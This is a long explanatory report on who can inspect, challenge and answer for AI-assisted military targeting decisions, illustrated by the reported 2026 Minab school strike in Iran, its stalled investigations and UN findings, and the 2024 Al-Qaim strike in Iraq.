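# Who can inspect, challenge and answer for AI outputs in disputed military decisions

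## How AI enters a military decision, and what it means to inspect, challenge and answer for it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose and rank targets, and draft intelligence reports. Most of the software that does this work is an AI decision support system, meaning that it informs a decision a human makes. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that such tools could help not only with targeting but in nearly any military process where people must interpret large volumes of mixed data and then act on it.

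The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces use to combine intelligence and build target lists. They relied on it in the air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, and that people asked what part the software had played in a strike on a school in Minab on the first day.

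When a strike kills the wrong people or an operation relies on a false report, people dispute what happened, whether it was lawful or who decided it. Settling the dispute requires records, and which records exist depends on how a headquarters processes a target.

### From sensor to strike

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides the US targeting procedure into six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage. Other armed forces divide the work differently, and the phases often overlap, but the basic steps are similar.

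In an invented case, an armed force suspects that its enemy assembles attack drones in a warehouse at the edge of a harbor town. The enemy did so until last year, when it moved out and a cooperative that repairs fishing boats moved in.

The first step is collection, in which satellites and drones photograph the warehouse and other sensors pick up phone and radio traffic around it. A sensor operator can log the wrong coordinates, an interpreter can assign a phone to the wrong person, and a collection manager can send the drone only when the yard is empty. The records from this step are the raw imagery and intercepts, with times and positions, and the orders that sent the sensors there.

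An analyst then opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages in which US forces keep intelligence, operational, planning and legal information about one potential target. The analyst may copy the building's old function from an earlier entry, and perhaps nobody will check whether it is still correct. The no-strike list, a separate register of hospitals, schools and other protected places, can also go out of date if staff do not update it when a building changes use. The folder preserves the entry, but the design of the database determines whether it also records who wrote the entry and when someone last checked it.

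A computer-vision model then goes through the imagery and marks fiberglass panels, small engines and propellers in the yard, all of which both drone builders and boat repairers use. The system labels the site a probable drone workshop, gives it a score of 0.91 and places it fourth on a list of sixty. Several people could have caused this mistake. The vendor's engineers may have trained the model on too few harbors, or an officer may have set the score threshold for the list too low. The analyst's outdated entry may also have been fed into the system, making the output look like independent confirmation. To reconstruct the error, an investigator would need the model version, the inputs, the score, the threshold and the list as it appeared on the screen. A rule that a folder should hold intelligence, operational, planning and legal information does not clearly require anyone to keep these records.

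People then check the target. Under the US manual, a commander may, but need not, ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target that carries a high risk of mistaken identity, and their answers do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. The danger lies partly in the order in which people see the evidence. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) singles out framing effects and confirmation bias as highly relevant to decision support. An analyst who reads "drone workshop, 0.91" before opening the photographs may well mistake hulls for wings. The vetting comments and the board's result go on file, but the file may not show how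 long anyone spent examining the evidence.

Next, trained staff estimate collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians and their property, and a military lawyer advises. Both work largely from the folder. If the boat repairers are missing from it, the estimate will be too low, and the lawyer's advice, however sound, will assume the building is still a warehouse. These steps leave a record of the estimate, the weapon it assumed and, if the lawyer wrote it down, the legal opinion.

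The commander approves, rejects or amends a draft list in which the warehouse is one of many entries. The manual forbids deciding on a strike by casualty estimates alone, and it requires strikes with especially high expected collateral damage to be referred to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A commander can still err by reviewing the warehouse entry for only a few seconds, or by having issued loose guidance weeks earlier. The approved list, the briefing slides and any minutes remain as records.

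A tasking order then goes to an aircrew, who must identify the target before firing and keep watching for changes. They can still enter a wrong coordinate or fail to report two men carrying an outboard motor across the yard. The order, the radio log and the aircraft's video are often the best evidence of the final minutes.

Damage assessment is the last step in the cycle. The first report confirms the hit and estimates the physical damage. Later reports cover the target's loss of function, the weapon's performance and collateral damage. An assessor who counts the collapsed roof as a destroyed drone workshop records the original mistake as a success. Klare describes how Maven can process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so such a mistake can go back into the system as data.

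All this assumes there is time to plan. When a target appears suddenly, US forces use dynamic targeting, which runs the same checks in less time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the same general standards for such targets but accept less detail about them before the strike. Investigators can therefore expect a less detailed file in the cases where people had the least time to think.

### The three rules

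The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs everyone in this chain. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, is the humanitarian organization that promotes that law, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirm that it covers all means and methods of warfare. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the duty to comply falls on the humans who use a system and not on the system itself. Three rules matter most in disputes over targeting:

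- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A working drone factory is a lawful target, and a boat repair shop is not.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not strike a lawful target if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. If the enemy still kept three drones in the warehouse but forty families slept next door, the strike would probably fail this test.
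- **Precautions in attack.** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and timing that reduce the harm. One more drone flight during working hours would have shown the boats.

States do not fully agree on how these rules fit together. NATO (2016) put distinction and the duty to minimize civilian harm in a single paragraph of its targeting doctrine. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that the duty to minimize collateral damage derives from proportionality, not distinction.

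The word "feasible" is harder to apply in practice, because what is feasible depends on the time available, and armed forces buy this software largely to save time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that a force which shortens its own decision time by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot then use lack of time to excuse skipping checks. This is an advocacy group's reading of the law. It seems hard to rebut when a commander is working through a planned list, but a commander under missile attack would have a different case.

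### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that this includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapon does not need their input to fire. The definition depends on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target or the specific group of targets. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the difference is who makes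 the judgment about the target.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare where the two technologies are used in the targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon works only in the execution of a mission. Decision support can be used earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and later, when they assess the damage. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system leads to an attack only if somebody believes the output and acts on it. An inquiry into an autonomous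 weapon will therefore concentrate on what its users could foresee when they switched it on, and an inquiry into decision support on what people did with the output.

The same hardware can count as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on a setting. The Patriot air defense system, for example, detects targets for an operator to fire at in manual mode and fires by itself in automatic mode. The classification has legal consequences, because states that must review the lawfulness of new weapons before use have not settled how far that duty extends to decision support software.

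### What a signature leaves out

Decision-support systems, by definition, leave the decision to a human, and officials can point to that person when a strike goes wrong. But an approval establishes only that someone with the authority to approve the strike did so. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgment, can turn the operator into a passive approver. At worst, they write, forces end up effectively using decision support as an autonomous weapon.

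There is little evidence on how often military users defer in this way. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. Where the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

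The cadets did better, and training may be the reason, though the study could not establish that. Both groups also failed to take up correct advice in about 45% of trials, but Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether this reflects distrust of the machine or confidence in a first answer. A twelve-minute survey of students is also weak evidence of how a targeting cell would behave on its third night shift.

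The researchers could measure how much the advice influenced people because they had each person's answer from before and after it. A signed target list contains only the answer given after the advice. Without the earlier answer, an investigator has to rely on indirect traces, such as how long the file stayed open, whether the analyst looked at the original imagery, and how often the unit rejected proposals. If a unit approved all sixty proposals it received in an hour, the signatures are weak evidence that anyone judged each proposal.

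Part of the difficulty lies in the models themselves. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says that a room of human planners with different expertise has built-in checks and balances, whereas the way an AI reaches a plan is almost impossible to understand. Human Rights Watch attributes opacity not only to the absence of readable reasoning but also to military classification, company secrets, poor documentation, missing information about the input data, and lack of time or training. Most of these result from choices that institutions can change, even if nobody ever learns to explain a neural network.

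### Inspection, challenge and responsibility

Inspection means that someone outside the chain of command can access the data, software, records or people behind a decision. A commander's review of a subordinate's strike is not inspection in this sense, even if it is honest and thorough. Inspection depends on an audit trail, the stored record from which someone can reconstruct a decision, including the software's role in it.

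Challenge means a procedure that lets someone contest an output or a decision and obliges the decision-maker to respond. For example, an analyst who thinks the warehouse looks like a boatyard makes a challenge by filing a written objection that stops the nomination until a senior officer answers it. Mentioning the doubt informally is not a challenge, because nobody has to respond.

Responsibility means being the party that must explain, pay or face punishment. It can fall on a state, a person or a company. Four questions bring these ideas to bear on any disputed outcome:

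1. **Who can see the evidence?** The force that struck the warehouse holds nearly all of it, and the vendor may hold the records of how the model was trained and changed.
2. **Who can compel its release?** A body that relies on voluntary disclosure may never learn what is missing.
3. **Who can contest the output, before or after the event?** Before the strike, only insiders know that the output exists. The boat repairers' families can object only afterwards, and they may not know that software was involved.
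4. **What remedy follows?** It may be a corrected database, a changed procedure, an apology, compensation or a prison sentence.

The answer to the last question depends on the kind of responsibility. Political responsibility means that ministers and senior officials must explain themselves to legislatures and voters, and may lose office. Disciplinary responsibility means that an armed force can reprimand, demote or dismiss its own members. Under criminal responsibility, a court can convict and punish an individual, but this normally requires proof of a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act. Under civil responsibility, a person, company or public body must compensate those it has wronged. State responsibility means that a state that has breached international law must stop the breach and make reparation.

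One form of accountability can occur without the others. A government might owe reparation for the warehouse even if no prosecutor could prove that any one person meant to hit civilians, and a minister might resign while the families receive nothing. Blanchard and Bruun hold that responsibility cannot pass from humans to a machine, but they also describe a "many hands" problem, in which a system's behavior reflects the decisions of many people from design to use. In the harbor town those people include the collection manager, the analyst, the vendor's engineers, the officer who set the threshold, the lawyer, the commander and the crew. Each may have made only a small mistake, or none that a court would punish. Some scholars therefore speak of a responsibility gap, meaning a class of harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

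## The strike on the Minab school, 2026

On February 28, 2026, in the opening hour of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. More than 150 people died, most of them children. Months later, the US government had still not published an account of why its forces aimed there. Public knowledge of the cause comes from unnamed officials, UN investigators, and former officers who described how targeting usually works. Most of them agree that old data put the school on a target list, but they disagree about what the software did with that data and whether the people who relied on it made a mistake or committed a crime.

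### How a school stayed on a target list

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* identifies the intended target as the Sayyid al-Shuhada complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Early reports left it unclear whether the missile missed the complex or hit the building that planners had chosen. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story from March, described a strike meant for a nearby Guard facility. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, reported that the school was on a US target list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that US records had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. If that is right, the missile hit the building it was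 aimed at, and the error was in the records and began years before the launch.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Department of Defense's intelligence service, supplied the classification. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the agency's data to set the coordinates. According to The New York Times (2026), the site's classification was old, although changes on the ground were visible. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

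Intelligence officers should update and verify such old target data with imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite pictures, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the same New York Times story. For Minab, either nobody made that check or whoever made it failed to identify the school.

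According to The Decoder, one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the note was stored in a tool with no link to the main target database, and the people who built the strike list never saw it.

Other warnings did reach people with authority. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, describes database warnings that much of the US forces' information on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, describes repeated warnings to re-verify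 the old intelligence.

The analyst's note and the database warnings point to different failures. The analyst, who had no say in the strike, identified the change at this site, but a badly connected system kept the note from the commanders who gave approval. The commanders did receive the warnings, but these covered targets well beyond Minab and seem to have indicated only that the intelligence was old. They therefore knew only that their information might be wrong.

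The site then had to get from a database onto the first day's target list. Former military leaders who know the process told Semafor that the complex was probably on a list the United States has compiled over decades. Central Command maintains this list, and military lawyers scrutinize it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The software reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

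US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. However, planners could have examined a fixed site such as a naval base long before the war.

Semafor's sources say human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This describes normal practice and does not establish that anyone looked at a recent photograph of Minab. Staff reportedly made no civilian-harm assessment for the site. By then, the department had cut back the office that Congress set up to prevent such accidents.

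The strike used Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly to coordinates loaded before launch. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, Orenstein (2026) counts three missiles and estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school at the time. Classes were under way, according to a UN transcript of a Human Rights Council debate in March.

### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182, partly because sources differ on who is included in the figure of 168. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 168 as the total reported by Iranian state media. Arab News' *UN demands 'justice' after Iran school strike* quotes the UN human rights chief using it for pupils, teachers, staff and relatives together. Cohen, also citing state media, reports 168 children and 14 adults, which adds up to the 182 that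 KSL printed.

Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives more detailed figures from Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri. He counted 156 dead: 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Those categories total 155, so the breakdown leaves out one person.

| Who gave the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
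|---|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most | Naharnet |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| UN human rights experts, March | at least 175 | no figure | UN |
| A legal analyst, March | at least 165 | no figure | Orenstein |

American organizations' figures differed in the same way. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. A month later, Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) put it at more than 150, including 120 children. The prosecutor's and the UN mission's tolls differed by no more than one death, and the prosecutor could say who the victims were, which is a reason to prefer the lower figures.

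### What Maven does

The Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to have software find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, puts imagery, intelligence reports and database entries on a shared map and runs computer-vision models on the imagery. Staff can also use it to take a target from first detection through approval to the choice of a weapon.

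According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that both US and Israeli forces were using the platform in the war. By March 11, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets.

The word "recommended" is ambiguous because Maven does so many jobs. A vision model might have examined recent imagery of Minab and marked the school as a naval building, which would be a recognition error. Maven might instead have pulled an existing DIA database entry and ranked it high enough for the first day. In that case the software added only speed and perhaps the appearance of fresh confirmation. Semafor's account supports the database explanation, because it describes current military AI as mostly an aid for finding unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites that planners already know. Determining which happened would require the stored output, along with its inputs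 and score.

### Whose job it was to notice old data

Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data. Palantir has replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data. The company has a reasonable case. The DIA owned the entry and had a duty to keep it current, and a vendor cannot verify every site in Minab from its offices. When a customer enters false information into a database, the software's developers are not usually to blame.

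This defense is weaker for a platform like Maven, which armed forces buy because it brings scattered sources together. The Los Angeles Times reporting describes a gap between sources, with the note in one system and the target in another. Somebody decided which systems to connect. If the department never asked for the analyst's tool to be linked, the failure is the department's. If the contract called for the link and Palantir did not build it, some of the responsibility moves to the company. No public document shows which of these happened.

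If Cohen's sources are right, the database contained warnings before the strike that its data was old. Maven might have displayed the warning next to the Minab entry, in which case the commanders saw it and went ahead. Or the warning might have been lost when the entry moved from the database into Maven, in which case the commanders saw a target that looked better supported than it was. An investigator could find out which happened by reconstructing the target list as it appeared on their screens. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, which suggests the warnings were visible somewhere, though perhaps not in Maven.

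Others blame humans and databases rather than the software. Semafor's sources say the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

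Even if all of this is true, it does not rule out the possibility that the software contributed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A system that works as programmed can therefore still produce more targets than reviewers can check. The evidence for the human-error view is also mostly indirect. Petraeus stated a belief, and Semafor's sources described what reviewers would have done under normal procedure.

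### What is known about Claude

Claude is a large language model made by Anthropic, which has had a dispute with the department over permitted uses. Claude works mainly with text, unlike a vision model, so it can summarize reports and answer an analyst's questions.

Accounts of Claude's role in the war differ. The Decoder says Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both accounts might be true if analysts turned those points of interest into targets. But forces also struck roughly 1,000 targets that day, so The Decoder's figure may credit Claude with the output of the whole system.

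The New York Times also reported in March that officials were examining whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence had caused the mistake. They have not published an answer. No public account establishes whether anyone used Claude on the Minab entry, what they asked it, whether it could read the 2019 note, or whether the department kept the exchange. The evidence therefore doesn't support either the claim that Claude chose the school or the claim that it had nothing to do with the choice.

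### The preliminary finding

The first official answer about who was responsible seems to have come from routine damage assessment, which US forces carry out in three stages after a strike. According to Cohen, staff completed two stages within a week, with the DIA taking part, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody had to appoint an investigator, because damage assessment is part of the normal targeting cycle. For the same reason, the department controlled the result, and the public heard of it only through officials who spoke without permission.

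The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two such officials on March 11 and pointed out that the finding contradicted President Trump's public claims about the strike. Outsiders could work out part of the finding because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks and only a handful of US allies do.

The preliminary finding established whose missile it was. It also provided early evidence of the cause. According to Cohen's sources, outdated intelligence was already emerging as a factor within a week. The finding did not show who had relied on that intelligence, or why.

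### The formal investigation

A formal investigation was announced in March, according to a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public (2026). An official said it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Iran Prism, a website without a named author, calls it an AR 15-6 investigation and says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on March 13.

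AR 15-6 is the US Army regulation for inquiries of this kind. A senior officer appoints an investigator, who gathers documents and testimony, makes findings on the balance of the evidence and recommends what to do. The findings become official only when the responsible authority approves them, and that authority may instead change them, reject them or send them back for more work. The outcome therefore depends on who receives the report as well as on the investigator's independence.

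At Minab, the interviews may count as inspection by an outsider, but the handling of the results does not. Department officials told reporters that they had given the case to a general from outside Central Command, whom they have not named. But the general's report went to Central Command, which had carried out the strike. Members of Congress say Central Command received an initial version in April and has held it since.

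Official accounts of the inquiry's progress did not become clearer over time. On May 19, about a month after the reported submission, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the department was "coming to an end" of the investigation. Shalev reports that Cooper also conceded that day that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July a department official told CNN that the investigation was ongoing. Another US official told Cohen that the findings had needed more examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That is plausible given what reporters have found about the data, but it does not explain why the department could not release what it had already established.

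AP (2026) published its own reconstruction on July 2, more than 120 days after the strike. By then the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor formally released any findings, and US generals held the report. When Fox News asked Trump that month whether he would release the findings, he said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted that there could be a conclusive report. He accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated".

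For comparison, in October 2015 a US gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Less than seven months later, Central Command published a long, redacted investigation report and announced that it had disciplined 16 service members. The procedure allows the command to publish a report if it wants to.

### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

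In the third and most thorough stage of damage assessment, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources say this review almost always follows a noteworthy strike, and that its absence here was unprecedented. As of early July, nobody had ordered it.

A US official told Cohen that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed an independent body with no ties to Central Command or to any agency involved in the strike. The concern about independence is fair, because the DIA had supplied the old target data and would have been reviewing its own error.

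But one of Cohen's sources replied that the DIA's review and the investigation could have gone ahead at the same time. The review would not have decided who was at fault, and the general could have weighed it as evidence, like any other statement from an interested party. Central Command also restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still bombing Iran could not learn from it. That restriction is hard to justify by any need for independence.

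Cohen's sources suspect another motive. A year earlier, a third-stage review by the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency had carried out the review without an express request. After the findings reached the press, the department fired the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse. According to the sources, leaders at the department and Central Command did not want a repeat. The sources are anonymous and may have their own quarrels with those leaders, but their explanation fits the sequence of events. It also suggests a weakness in the procedure, because if the command under examination has to order the review, it can avoid an unwelcome result by not ordering one.

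### Congress and the wait for publication

Democratic members of Congress pressed the department in hearings and letters. In a letter to Hegseth and Cooper, about two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". They also asked what the department was doing to prevent another such strike. Senators separately asked inspectors general to look into the matter.

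The senators' letter was only a request from the minority party, so the department could ignore it. The senators did not appoint the investigator and had no control over publication. Their demand for an unclassified account was still well chosen, because the department could explain the decision and still protect its intelligence sources. Cohen's sources say that the department and Central Command were by then using classification powers to restrict even basic planning details that the service branches had usually shared.

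The outcome was then reportedly postponed until after the midterm elections of November 3. On October 23, EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished and the role of AI as unresolved. No release had surfaced by early December 2026. By then the formal investigation had run for almost nine months, and its reported first version was more than seven months old.

### The UN fact-finding mission

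The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran is the only official body to have published a finding on the strike, but it has no power over the US armed forces. The UN Human Rights Council, an assembly of 47 states, created the mission in 2022, and Sara Hossain chairs it. The Council's president appoints the mission's members, who serve as independent experts, not as UN staff. The mission reports to the Council and the UN publishes its reports, so neither the US nor the Iranian government can withhold them.

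The mission dealt mainly with the conduct of the Iranian government. Its mandate, set out in an earlier report (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026), was to investigate serious human rights violations and to collect and preserve evidence. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) later added an urgent investigation into crimes against people who protested from December 28, 2025. Neither text mentions American missiles, and a US lawyer might argue that the mission went beyond its task. But the general part of the mandate covers "recent and ongoing serious human rights violations" without limiting who might have committed them. In the earlier report, the mission also found that Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity, which makes it difficult to dismiss the mission as biased toward Tehran.

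The Council had debated the attack on the school in March, at the request of Iran, China and Cuba. According to Arab News, the UN human rights chief told the session that the duty to investigate lay with those who had carried out the attack, and asked for the findings to be made public. The mission's report is dated September 14, almost six months later.

The mission's finding rests on the "reasonable grounds" standard. UN missions generally consider this standard met when reliable information would lead an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that an event happened as described. It is high enough to justify a criminal investigation but well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction. The mission did not try anyone and had no power to punish anyone.

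Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News story, reports the mission's finding that Tomahawk missiles struck a clearly identifiable school, killing more than 150 people. The mission also found that missiles in a separate strike released clouds of tungsten pellets over a clearly identifiable sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 civilians. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), investigators found that US forces had acted recklessly beforehand. Le Poidevin's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the conclusion that both strikes were war crimes.

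Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission could establish what the building looked like from outside, which weapon hit it and who died. But it had no official answer about what the commanders saw on their screens, and it could not compel one.

### Honest mistake or war crime

The mission found reasonable grounds for "the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, as quoted by Naharnet. It did not accuse the United States of trying to kill schoolchildren. The defense is that commanders mistakenly believed they were attacking a naval facility, and that a war crime requires more than a mistake.

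This defense has good legal support. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg held that a court must judge a commander on the situation as it appeared at the time. Central Command concluded that the strike on the Kunduz hospital was not a war crime because the crew had not known what they were hitting. Nothing made public suggests that anyone who approved the Minab strike knew the building was a school.

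The mission's choice of crime is also open to objection. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a ban on indiscriminate attacks. A Tomahawk flying to the exact coordinates of one building does not look indiscriminate in the ordinary sense. A lawyer for the commanders could say that they directed the attack at a specific objective but had misidentified it. On that view, the fault was a failure to take precautions, which means the state broke the law but does not necessarily make anyone a war criminal.

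The mission avoids this problem by relying on recklessness, which means seeing a risk and going ahead anyway. If commanders fire without caring whether their information is still true, it is doubtful that they have directed the attack at a military objective in any meaningful sense. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a related view in its 2003 trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. It held that an attack on civilians can be willful if the attacker was reckless, but not if the attacker was merely negligent, which means failing to notice the risk.

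The 2019 note does not help prove recklessness, because the commanders apparently never saw it. It suggests negligence in how the department built and connected its systems. The database warnings are much more damaging. If senior officers read a warning that their intelligence was severely out of date and bypassed it to save time, they knew of a risk and accepted it. A fresh look at the target would likely have revealed that the building was recognizable as a school and in use.

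Two points still favor the defense. First, the warnings reportedly concerned a large body of targets, and knowing that some entries are probably wrong is different from knowing of a serious risk at a particular building. A prosecutor would have to connect a named commander to the Minab entry. Second, the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has published the text of the warnings.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than in many cases, because the target was a fixed site that planners had known about for years, and the United States and its ally chose the day the war began. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse, and that argument fits these facts very well. Anyone making this excuse would have to show that it was impossible to check so many targets, which raises the question of why there had to be so many on the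 first day.

The department's law of war manual is also a problem for the commanders. Under a 2023 revision, they are to presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The old DIA entry did indicate one, but it carried a warning that it might be years out of date. An honest-mistake defense would probably depend on whether the entry still counted as good information.

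On the public evidence, the mission's finding is defensible at its own standard of proof, although the label "indiscriminate" is contestable. The same evidence would not be enough to convict anyone. A failure to take feasible precautions is easier to establish, and the United States could owe reparation for it even if every officer acted in good faith. The mission called for full compensation for the victims, but it cannot order a payment. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could not easily take the case. The US military still holds the warnings and the log of who bypassed them, which are the records needed to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

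## The 2024 airstrikes in Iraq and the missing record of AI use

The US military seems to hold the records that could show what went wrong in the Minab case, but after an earlier strike it said it could not tell whether AI had played any part. On the night of February 2 to 3, 2024, a US missile hit a parked car in Al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few meters away. The military later accepted that it had killed him. An official said in February 2024 that machine learning had helped find that night's targets, but in March 2026 Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether the Al-Qaim strike was one of those the official had described.

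### The official account

The United States was retaliating for a drone attack on January 28 that killed three of its service members in Jordan. Central Command (2024) announced that its forces had struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In February, Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to narrow down targets for these strikes (*US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*). She stressed that forces used the algorithms to find possible targets, not to verify or fire at them, and that a human checked every step.

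The military took most of a year to reach a conclusion about Al-Qaim. CJTF-OIR (2024), the US-led task force against Islamic State, still had the case under review in May. Its *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), dated December 31, put the combined toll for Al-Qaim and a site in Syria at two civilians, "more likely than not". The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) then counted one man killed at Al-Qaim and nobody at the Syrian site, with no explanation for the difference. The unit involved had not interviewed witnesses or visited the site, although airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike.

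In January 2025 a US Air Force general signed a two-line letter of condolence to the family. It named al-Rawi but did not describe how he died. The annual report listed a voluntary payment as under consideration, but al-Rawi's brother Anmar says the family never received one.

### What the reporters asked

*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) grew out of the casualty files that the monitoring group keeps on air campaigns. Airwars researchers gathered 33 sources on Al-Qaim, including Facebook posts, local journalists and official statements. Most described al-Rawi as a civilian, but one post listed him among a militia brigade's dead, so Airwars counted him only in its upper estimate. The task force's reports name Airwars as the source of the allegation.

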